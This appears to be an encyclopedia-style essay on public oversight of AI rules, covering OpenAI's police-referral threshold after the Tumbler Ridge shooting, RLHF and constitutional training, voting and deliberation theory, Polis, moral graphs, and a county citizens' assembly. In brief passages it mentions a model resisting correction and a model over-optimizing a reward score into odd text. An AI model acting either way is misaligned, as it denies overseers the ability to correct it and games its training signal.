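# Public participation and the combining of public values in the oversight of AI systems

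## What it means for the public to oversee an AI system

Widely used AI systems apply rules about matters people disagree on, such as what a chatbot will tell a teenager about weapons, how a hiring filter ranks applicants, and when a company passes a user's conversation to the police. A fairly small number of employees at AI companies and public agencies write most of those rules. Public oversight of AI covers the ways everyone else can find out about the rules, examine them and get them changed. The subject draws on political theory, the mathematics of voting, and the engineering of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

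### A rule about calling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its automated monitoring flagged the account and staff reviewed it. The reviewers also had to decide whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that the company had not made a referral because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was its threshold. Eight months after the ban, the same person, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public.

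The residents of Tumbler Ridge had a stake in that threshold. They belong to the affected public, meaning the people whose interests a system touches, whether or not they use it. So do ordinary users who want their conversations kept private. OpenAI described the rule publicly two months after the ban, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post mostly about mental health. According to the post, a small team reviews flagged conversations and may refer a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, reported that the post angered people who objected to the company scanning chats and reporting any of them. After the shooting, people complained instead that the company had reported too little.

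OpenAI had begun revising the rule before the shooting, several months ahead of its letter of February 26, 2026. With advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts, it made the criteria flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. In her telling, the reviewers applied the old rule correctly, and the rule itself led to the decision not to refer the account. British Columbia disputes this. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) describes the province's lawsuit, which alleges that the review team recommended a referral and company leaders refused. No court has tested the allegation.

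### Information, judgment and power

Oversight here means the ability to learn what a system does, judge it against a standard, and have it changed or stopped. A person or body can have one of these abilities without the others, as the Canadian case shows.

The public lacks information most of all. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the chat records and the company declined, so outsiders do not know what the user wrote or how the chatbot replied. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). But it gave no earlier figures or count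 of the cases that reviewers considered and dropped, so the public cannot tell whether 200 referrals reflect a cautious policy or an intrusive one. Regular public reports are due to begin in early 2027.

"Imminent threat" is a standard for deciding a single case. Whether "imminent" is the right threshold depends on how many needless police visits people will accept to avoid one missed threat. Reviewers inside the company can apply the standard without answering that question, but whoever set the threshold has already answered it, at least implicitly.

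Canadian ministers met the company after the shooting and within two days had written commitments, including a direct point of contact for Canadian police and continued work on the referral criteria. The ministers had real influence, but they were cabinet members acting after people had died, and what they obtained were promises. The province and the victims' families are now seeking a remedy in the California courts.

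Several familiar activities resemble oversight but provide only part of it. Companies learn what users dislike from feedback such as complaint forms and thumbs-down buttons, but they decide what to do about it, and people who do not use the product are left out. Market research measures what people would use or buy, not what they think a system should be allowed to do to others. Participation in design can give people real influence over a rule before release, but their role ends there unless they can also see how the finished system behaves and reopen the decision.

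Staff review of individual decisions is the easiest practice to mistake for oversight, because developers often describe it as human supervision. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one such procedure. Classifiers and other tools flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it for a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and outside experts help with hard cases. Users can appeal against enforcement. These steps decide only whether one conversation meets the threshold for action. They give nobody outside the company a way to question that threshold, and a person endangered by a decision not to act would never hear of it and so could not appeal.

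AI developers also use "oversight" in a narrower sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, asks the model not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for example when they tell it to stop. This is important for safety because no one can control a model that resists correction. But even if a model accepts every correction from its developer, the people it affects may still have no way to influence it.

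### How a language model gets its behavior

The points at which the public could intervene depend on how a model learns its behavior. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of writing. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of writing, including abuse and bad advice, because its training text contained all of these. It does not reliably answer questions helpfully, so developers usually train it further on examples of good answers.

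Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then refines the behavior. Annotators, often contractors, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. The usual method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

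P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that earn higher scores. They subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

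Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer a cautious answer to a medical question and 27 prefer a frank one. The reward model learns to score the cautious answer about one point higher, and the last stage of RLHF trains the language model to be more cautious with everyone. The minority's choices narrow the gap but don't change which answer scores higher. RLHF therefore already combines conflicting views, whether or not anyone designed it to. Pooling comparisons this way is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats.

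Anthropic researchers introduced a variant, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train the reward model on these choices, which replace many of the human comparisons. People therefore exercise judgment more through the wording of the principles and less through thousands of small choices. An outsider can read the principles and object to a line, which is hardly possible with a file of comparisons. Testing is still needed to find out how the model applies that line in a given case.

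The text can be much longer than a list. A behavior specification is a document that describes how a model should behave, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish one. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. Users can change defaults such as tone, but no one can override a small set of hard rules, such as the rule against helping a user make a bomb. These hard rules are constraints, meaning limits on what a system may do rather than goals it should pursue. Anthropic's constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly describes values and relies on the model to use judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Relying on values instead puts outside critics at a serious disadvantage, because it is harder to show that a model has violated a value than that it has broken a rule.

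Company staff write both documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and an internal group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Public comments arrive through feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, and OpenAI reports that they have led to many changes. Both companies have also run experiments in which members of the public helped to shape such principles.

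A specification is also an imperfect guide to what a model does. According to OpenAI, training can lag behind the text or teach something the text forbids, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The company has released a set of test scenarios to measure the gap between the specification and the model's behavior. The specification also leaves out much of what users and bystanders experience, because it describes the model and leaves monitoring and enforcement to other policies. For example, the threshold for calling the police is a rule for OpenAI's staff, so a successful public consultation on how the model should answer could have left it unaddressed.

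### Where public views can enter

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people have legitimate and conflicting preferences at nearly every stage of an AI system's development, although a few decision-makers now make most of the decisions. The table condenses the paper's stages to six and applies them to software that screens job applications.

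| Point of entry | The decision | A question for a hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to deploy at all | Is an AI system acceptable for this use? | May an employer let software rank applicants? |
| Training data | Which examples does the system learn from? | Do past hiring decisions count, with their biases? |
| Preference comparisons and labels | Whose judgments define a good output? | Who decides which applications are strong? |
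| Behavior specification | Which rules and values apply? | May the filter mark people down for a gap in employment? |
| Release | Has the finished system met its requirements? | Is the measured bias low enough? |
| Monitoring in use | Does it still behave acceptably, and who can act if not? | Do complaints from rejected applicants lead to a correction? |

People can set conditions on the deployment of a system as well as approve or reject it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people state the minimum requirements under which they would accept a system, such as a ceiling on bias, and that these requirements later bind the developer. Someone must still judge whether the system has met a requirement, even one that looked clear on paper, which connects the first row of the table to the fifth. Bachmann and colleagues would also require a new authorization for each use, since companies often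 repurpose general systems and a person might welcome a model for help with writing but reject it for recruiting.

People often take part without having any influence, particularly when they supply data. Those who post reviews, or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, help to produce training data, often without realizing it and with no say in what developers build from it. Few members of the public have views on more technical choices like a model's architecture, though they may care about its effects, such as energy use or whether anyone can explain a decision. For these choices, the paper allows for intermediaries with the necessary expertise, such as civil society organizations or regulators.

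Bachmann and colleagues largely set monitoring aside as a matter for larger-scale governance. That is reasonable for a mathematical framework, but it omits the stage at which the Tumbler Ridge rule operated. Before release, the public can choose from the widest range of options but has the least evidence about how the system will behave. After release, evidence accumulates, and outsiders can collect some of it themselves. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, includes TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). By then, though, people have come to depend on the system, and it is harder to change.

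### Combining preferences and reasoning together

People will disagree at any of these points, and there are two main traditions of thought about what to do next. One is social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation rules, which combine many people's views into one collective result. It takes those views as given. For example, each voter ranks the candidates, and a rule picks the winner. Theorists propose desirable properties, called axioms, and work out which rules satisfy them. Bachmann and colleagues treat an AI system as an aggregation rule, written f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is what one affected person or group wants, and Y is the system's answer. One axiom, anonymity, requires that a voter's identity make no difference to the result. A system that ignores everyone satisfies this axiom, so equal treatment is not evidence that people have influence.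 Bachmann and colleagues therefore consider other axioms too, including participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by stating a preference than by keeping quiet.

Deliberative theorists doubt that people already have settled preferences to collect. Hardly anyone has a considered opinion on how probable an attack must be before a chatbot company should call the police, and an opinion given to a pollster in thirty seconds may change after a conversation with a psychiatrist or a privacy lawyer. Deliberation lets people hear evidence and respond to each other's reasons first. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lot deliberate in this way and then make recommendations. Only a small group can deliberate properly, however, and the process requires a good deal of trust in whoever picks the witnesses. Deliberation also doesn't guarantee agreement.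 An assembly on police referrals might well finish with half its members wanting a lower threshold than the other half, and it would then need a voting rule. Bachmann and colleagues, who work in the social choice tradition, accept that many decisions about AI need deliberation before any aggregation, because most of the people affected are not experts. They would have a deliberative council decide how much weight each group's preferences get.

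## Who should have a say, and why

Before people can vote or deliberate, someone has to decide who takes part. That decision is easier once it is clear why the public should take part at all. Some advocates expect participation to produce better systems. Others think people are entitled to a say in the rules that govern them, even if their participation doesn't improve those rules.

### The argument from contested values

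In outline, the case for such a claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules built into an AI system settle contested questions of value for other people.
2. Expertise cannot settle those questions.
3. People who exercise power over others on such questions must be able to justify it to them.
4. The people affected therefore have a claim to a share in the decision.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, trace the case for democratic methods to moral disagreement. Reasonable people disagree about what an AI system should do and nobody can prove an answer, so whoever writes the rule cannot defend it by showing that it is correct. Advocates of democratic methods hope to justify the rule politically instead, on the grounds that the people living under it helped to make it. Training methods such as RLHF and Constitutional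 AI cannot provide the missing justification, because they put values into a model in the same way whether philosophers or the public chose those values.

Users who dislike a system's rule can often switch to another system, and then it is hard to argue that the rule was imposed on them. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily buy meat another way, nobody has coerced them, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. That may no longer hold if the assistant has become the standard way to shop and is hard to avoid. Keeping several differently aligned systems on the market might therefore prevent coercion without a vote. This works well for an adult choosing a writing assistant, but it doesn't help the residents of Tumbler Ridge, who had no account to cancel, or a job applicant, who cannot choose the employer's software.

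Critics of public participation also point out that lay people misjudge technical risks. The usual reply is a division of labor. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, proposes that residents decide on objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts work within those limits. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes much the same for governments and companies. But values and technique are harder to separate in practice. How many innocent families a welfare agency may investigate to catch one fraudster is a question of value, but a sensible answer depends on what the software can achieve. The experts who describe the available trade-offs can also steer the choice, so participants need evidence from more than one source.

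A subtler challenge is that experts might have a method for acting under moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The expert assigns each moral theory a probability, multiplies it by how highly the theory rates an option, and adds up the results. Suppose an expert gives a 60% probability to a theory that rates a certain restriction at +1 and 40% to a theory that rates it at −2. The total is −0.2, so under this rule the expert should drop the restriction. At 70% and 30%, the total is +0.1, so the expert should keep it. Someone still has to choose the probabilities and put rival theories on a common scale, and reasonable people will disagree about both, so the method doesn't end the dispute.

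The most serious objection to public participation is that elected governments already represent the public. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that wider participation would duplicate existing structures and consume resources, which leads to injustices of its own. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply with the example of Dutch municipalities, where civil servants introduced algorithms on their own authority, without involving citizens. They concede that much of the problem would disappear if an elected government had ordered the algorithms, although officials could still have ignored some affected groups. Himmelreich could fairly answer that the municipal councils should have voted on the algorithms.

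Private companies often have no equivalent of the council. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) uses the example of Anthropic's constitution, in which the company explains its principles at length, but no democratic body has the authority to determine them. A legislature could create such a body, so Himmelreich's preference for better government is compatible with more participation.

One can also question whether people who are owed a justification are owed a share in the decision, since a company could publish excellent reasons and still decide alone. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) sets out three standards for power: people should use it for the right purposes, follow the right procedures, and have the authority to use it. Good reasons meet only the first. Anyone who thinks only results matter will reject the other two, and for them the case for participation has to rest on its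 practical benefits.

Finally, some views seem to deserve no weight, such as a majority's wish for a chatbot to mock a religious minority. Having a say does not entitle people to get their way. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, treats equal rights, including freedom of religion and speech, as part of what makes a decision democratic, so a majority has no democratic authority to remove them. People with bigoted views can still vote on everything else. Steingrüber and Baum add that equality and inclusion are themselves values, which some participants might reasonably reject, so the procedure rests on assumptions that it cannot itself justify. Every procedure has this problem. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), the realistic aim is for people to accept that the process was fair and well considered, even when they think the decision was wrong.

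### The practical argument

People who live with a system notice harms that its developers miss. For example, a benefits claimant knows that an irregular income looks like fraud on a form the developer may never have filled in. This reason for participation is independent of the argument above, but it is weaker in one way, because a company that cares only about results has no further reason to share power if interviews or better testing would produce the same information.

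A mathematical version of the argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Real voters, however, influence each other and share misconceptions. Steingrüber and Baum also note that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which suits a question like whether a filter misreads irregular incomes but fits badly with an argument that begins from uncertainty about whether moral questions have correct answers.

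Wielinga and Buijsman think that being heard matters even when the outcome stays the same. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. People did think it fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and overrule the algorithm, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have discovered that the original division was hard to improve on.

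The experiment also measured perceived fairness, but how strongly this supports a claim of legitimacy depends on how legitimacy is defined. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as an audience's judgment that someone exercises power rightfully, so perceptions are direct evidence of it. On the view in *Automatic Authorities*, a company could make people feel heard and still have no right to decide.

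*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of argument. It proposes that every individual and community affected by AI has a right to shape, criticize and govern it. The proposal is modeled on the "right to the city" of the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who wanted residents, as well as planners and markets, to shape urban life. Existing rights to an explanation or an appeal help one person with one decision, while the Right to AI would extend to a system's objectives, its data and the level of risk it may impose. People would exercise it through local AI councils and public audits, among other means. The paper also describes four tiers of involvement, the lowest of which treats people as consumers who can at most fill in a survey.

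Mushkani and colleagues give four grounds for the right. Decisions that affect the public need its input. Models trained on large datasets tend to misrepresent minorities. A few companies can narrow what people come to believe by filtering what they read. And the public produced the training data. The first three grounds depend on who is affected, but the last applies to anyone whose writing helped to train a model, even if the model never affects them.

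### The all-affected principle and the boundary problem

Political theorists have argued for decades over who should have a say in a decision. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), defines the all-affected principle as giving a say to all and only those whom a decision affects. Warren, in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017), attributes its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

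Nobody can list the affected people in advance, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to consult the people affected by its threshold for calling the police. They would include the victims of attacks that the police might have prevented if the threshold is high, and users who receive needless visits if it is low. The group therefore can't be identified until the threshold is set, but the group was supposed to set it. Who belongs to the group also depends on which options are considered. If nobody proposes to stop scanning chats, the people who would have benefited from that are left out. Theorists call the general question of who belongs to a democratic public the boundary problem.

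The philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a solution in a 2007 paper. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates it as the view that the public should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This removes the circle, because membership no longer depends on what the group decides. It also gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal but grants that it may be politically impossible. He also argues that including too many people does no harm, since those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference.

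That last claim is too strong. Random votes cancel out on average, but not in any particular ballot. If 100 affected people favor a proposal by 60 to 40 and 10,000 others vote by tossing a coin, the coin tossers' margin will typically be around 100 votes in one direction or the other. The margin among the affected people is only 20, so their majority gets its way only about 58% of the time.

Other theorists narrow the principle. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the version limited to people who are actually affected. A rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those whom a decision coerces or places under a duty. It includes fewer people, but it leaves out those who live downwind of another country's factories and would leave out the families in Tumbler Ridge for the same reason. *Defining the demos* would exclude outsiders from the decision and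 forbid the deciding group to harm them. For AI, this would mean strict limits on what companies may do to non-users, though someone would still have to decide which risks are acceptable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy is more skeptical, and treats the all-affected principle as a starting point for discussion. If failing to help counts as affecting someone, buying a candy bar affects every poor person who could have had the money. It is also unclear what having a say requires. Canadians can have a say over acid rain through their government's negotiations with the United States, for example, without voting in American elections. The entry favors a looser requirement that institutions give people the power to protect their legitimate interests. This version is probably the most usable for AI systems, because it identifies who has a claim but leaves open whether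 they should get a vote, a seat on a board, a bargaining position or a right to complain.

### Four candidate publics

"The public" could mean users, affected non-users, the citizens of a state, or humanity as a whole. The table compares these groups for software that selects welfare claims for investigation, a companion chatbot that minors use, and a general model available in many countries.

| Public | Welfare screening tool | Companion chatbot | Model used in many countries |
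|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Caseworkers | Teenagers and adults, some of them attached to the product | People with internet access and a well-supported language |
| Affected non-users | Claimants and their families | Parents, siblings, classmates | People whom users screen, write about or deceive |
| Citizens of a state | Those who fund the scheme and elect its overseers | Voters who can set age limits | One country's voters, deciding for the rest |
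| Humanity | Almost no stake | Little stake in most rules | The right scale, but without an institution to represent it |

A company that collects "user feedback" on the welfare tool will hear from caseworkers, who may like it because it saves them time. Citizens have the best claim to decide what the scheme is for and how much it should cost. Song argues that the state is where people have equal rights, enough solidarity to listen to one another, and representatives they can identify, and that an electorate redrawn for every issue would lack the state's stability. But most citizens will never face an investigation, and some claimants are residents without a vote. Claimants therefore need their own say in decisions about errors and appeals.

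The people most affected by the chatbot may be too young to vote. For such cases, Goodin proposes a guardian, who must know the person's interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ. Parents usually qualify, but they are less suitable when the question is whether the chatbot should tell them what a teenager confides in it, because their interests can conflict with the teenager's. Teenagers can explain their own side of that question, with help from an independent advocate if necessary.

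No existing electorate fits a model used around the world. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), objects that AI governance forums have excluded much of the globe, and proposes linking local and national assemblies to international meetings such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was due in July 2026. Song rejects a single world electorate, and her doubts about solidarity on that scale are reasonable, but not every rule needs a world electorate. Countries can differ on how a chatbot discusses religion, but they cannot sensibly differ on whether it helps to make a biological weapon, because the victims could be anywhere.

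### Choosing and weighting representatives

Only a few members of each of these publics can take part in person. Wielinga and Buijsman observe that people may more readily accept representatives they elected, while those chosen by lot tend to resemble the population more closely. Elections for AI rules are rare, so organizers mostly choose among random samples, organized groups and volunteers.

A random sample protects against the loudest people dominating, but it can miss a small group altogether. If one person in 50 receives a certain benefit, a random panel of 100 will include two recipients on average, but none about 13% of the time. Organized groups, such as a claimants' union or a disability charity, bring expertise and are still there when the developer changes the system a year later. However, the people they speak for may not have authorized them to do so, and people without an organization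 go unheard. *The urban right to AI* concedes that organized interests can capture a participatory body. Volunteers cost little and are motivated, but they are disproportionately people with free time, and Song points out that time for politics depends partly on money.

Payment helps with that, and it also addresses a concern about exploitation. Wielinga and Buijsman warn that members of a marginalized group can end up doing unpaid work that mainly helps a company launch its product more smoothly. Some people cannot take part even for pay. Many recipients of unemployment benefits, for example, are too ill to work, and so too ill to serve on a committee. Officials would have to learn about their needs in other ways, such as informal conversations.

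A separate question is whether the people most affected should have more influence. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö distinguishes an equal chance to take part from influence in proportion to a person's stake, and thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Suppose a change to the welfare tool saves 90 taxpayers €10 each and costs ten claimants €200 each. The change passes by 90 to 10 if everyone's vote counts equally, but fails by 2,000 to 900 if votes are weighted by the money each person has at stake.

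Stakes are seldom so easy to measure, and people have a reason to exaggerate them. Wielinga and Buijsman, drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, argue instead that oppressed people should get special representation because they otherwise have little power over those who make the rules. This avoids measuring stakes, but someone must still decide which groups qualify. A modest option is to recruit extra people with a special claim to a say onto a panel, so that the other members have to answer them in person, and to report their votes separately.

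## How people's views are gathered

The wording of a question affects how a panel answers it. In an American survey experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 46% of people said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 62% of a similar sample said it should not allow them, even though the two questions describe the same policy. Wording can have the same effect on questions about AI. A survey asking whether a chatbot company should warn the police about a user who describes a shooting would probably find wide support. A survey asking whether the company should search private conversations for signs of violence would probably find less, although the company would have to do something like that to know when to warn the police.

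Elicitation covers methods of finding out what people want or value. In the simplest methods, people accept or reject a statement, such as "the company should report any threat against a school". In a ranking, they put several options in order, such as three replies a chatbot might give to a user who mentions a gun. Interviews can also gather the reasons and values behind a choice. Deliberation aims at considered judgments, the opinions people hold after deliberating. These can take several weekends to form, while accepting or rejecting a statement takes seconds.

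### Polis

Polis is open-source software that gathers opinions from large groups online. Taiwanese officials and volunteers used it in 2015 to work out how to regulate Uber. An organizer sets a topic and writes a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements, which the organizer may screen before others vote on them. Participants cannot reply to each other, so they cannot attract attention by starting arguments.

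The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which people differ most, and plots everyone on a two-dimensional map using the top two, so that people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into a few opinion groups, and the software lists the statements that set each group apart.

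Suppose 1,000 people discuss police referrals and fall into groups of 600 and 400. In the larger group, 85% agree that staff should need a court order to read a chat, compared with 20% in the smaller group. An ordinary poll would report 59% support without showing the split. When the statement is that the company should publish its referral numbers, 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group agree. Polis identifies statements like this one with a score for group-aware consensus, which is high only if every group tends to agree. Anthropic has used Polis to gather principles for training a model.

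The map depends heavily on which statements people submit. If participants write twenty versions of the same complaint about privacy, attitudes to privacy will dominate the map, and a disagreement that only one statement touches may not show up at all. Vague statements also tend to attract wide agreement. Every group might accept that "AI should treat people fairly", but a developer couldn't use that agreement to decide where to set a threshold. Most Polis exercises rely on volunteers, so the size of a group on the map is weak evidence of its share of the population.

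### Are preferences the right thing to collect?

Agreement votes and rankings record what people prefer but not why. The comparisons used in RLHF have the same limitation. An annotator who picks the more cautious of two medical answers may care about safety, dislike the other answer's tone, or be in a hurry. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limitation makes preferences a poor basis for AI systems and the institutions around them.

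Edelman and colleagues mainly object that a preference can reflect anything that influences a choice, including addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others. In the data, a user who wants friendship but ends up scrolling for hours looks like a user who wants to scroll. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices people make while addicted, or by asking what a person would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that each fix depends on a judgment from outside the theory, such as what counts as addiction. Even deciding what to ask takes such a judgment, because nobody can ask about every possible pair of outcomes. An interviewer who wants to know whether a person values integrity must already understand that a choice between truth and kindness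 would reveal it.

Preferences stated without reasons also give people nothing to debate. If one group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another would restrict some speech to protect people's dignity, each can respond to the other's reasons. But if the groups report only opposite rankings, their dispute looks like a difference in taste.

Edelman and colleagues also criticize written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, because a text can mix values with slogans and the model has to guess how a vague phrase applies to a new case. Ordinary prose can state reasons, so this criticism is less convincing for a document that explains itself at length, but the format does not require a document to do so.

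They propose an alternative called "thick models of value". These are structured descriptions that separate lasting values from other influences, represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and record the reasons behind each value so that it can guide decisions in new situations. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

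One of the examples is moral graph elicitation, which three of the paper's authors, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, had tested in 2024 with 500 Americans. It works as follows:

1. A participant reads a difficult request to a chatbot, such as a girl asking for advice about an abortion, and describes how the chatbot should respond.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what matters in that situation. It looks past slogans and fixed rules to the things a person would pay attention to when choosing well.
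3. The model writes these up as a short "values card", which the participant can correct.
4. Participants then read about someone who used to act on one card's value in this situation and now acts on another's. They judge whether that person has become wiser.
5. Each shared judgment becomes an arrow from one value to the other. The arrows together form the moral graph, and the values that most arrows lead to are the ones the group considers wisest in that context.

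Suppose one card for the abortion request is about whether the girl can think without pressure, and another is about which adults she trusts. If most participants think moving from the first to the second is a gain in wisdom, the chatbot should begin by asking about those adults. In the trial, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose in the graph even though nobody had identified those people as experts. The results are encouraging, but they come from three prompts and rest largely on participants' own reports of satisfaction.

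There is a long-standing case against replacing preferences with values. The economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. On this view, an interviewer who sets some wants aside as mere tastes or pressures is overruling the person who has them. The comparison with a grammar doesn't fully answer this objection, because the rule about what counts as a value already excludes some people's convictions. For example, a participant who believes that abortion is always wrong holds a fixed rule, and an interview designed to look behind fixed rules will restate that belief as something milder. The interviewing model also writes the text on the card, and a tired participant may accept a flattering summary. Finally, people don't always act on the values they state. Those who say they value privacy often give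 it up for a small discount, and it isn't obvious that the statement is more sincere than the purchase.

Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from those they would have with correct information and careful thought, so the two sides are closer than they appear. How much the difference matters depends on the decision. A ranking is enough for choosing a chatbot's default tone, but a developer setting a threshold for police referrals also needs people's reasons, because the rule will apply to cases that nobody ranked.

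### A citizens' assembly in Snohomish County

Interviews record the values people already have, whereas a citizens' assembly lets people change their minds before anyone writes down the result. Snohomish County, Washington, held an assembly on its government's use of AI over three weekends in May and June 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) traces the idea partly to the radio station's reporting, with Cascade PBS, on city officials who had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy.

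Civic Genius, a nonprofit program, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. It mailed 15,000 letters to people on voter and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organizations and care providers to reach residents without a permanent address (Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*). It selected 40 respondents who together reflected the county's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and neighborhoods. Members received $500 for about 40 hours' work. That is about $12.50 an hour, below the state's minimum wage. The organizers also provided childcare.

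New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* states that 40 residents deliberated, but Barrett and Greene report that 32 people came on the first day and 29 helped make the final recommendations. Letters went to people chosen by lottery, but the members then selected themselves by answering and continuing to attend.

On the first weekend, specialists in technology, law and government gave talks and took questions, and members studied a list of the AI tools the county already had, including license plate readers and a program that suggests questions to 911 operators. On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to make an obtuse AI operator understand. They then posted draft proposals on the walls, and others added comments on sticky notes. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and some members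 wanted the limit nearer 5%. On the last weekend, members edited the drafts and voted anonymously on their phones.

A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. They included telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system, keeping final decisions with humans, and creating an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 23 of 29 votes (79%), one short of passing. The final report still listed it as having "broad support", along with other proposals that had won more than half the votes. The 35 recommendations that passed do not show that most members wanted some protection for jobs.

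The assembly's question also limited the answers it could give. Members were asked to advise on how the county should use AI, but some had hoped it wouldn't use AI at all. "Why are we here if they're already using this", one asked on seeing the list of tools, with an expletive. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioral specialist, complained that facilitators kept cutting short discussion of the environmental cost of data centers. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on this, which the organizers eventually agreed to attach as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended the focus in an interview for *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), saying the assembly had a specific question to answer for the council. That defense is fair, because a county has little control over the national growth of data centers, but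 the people who set the question still decided what the assembly could be about.

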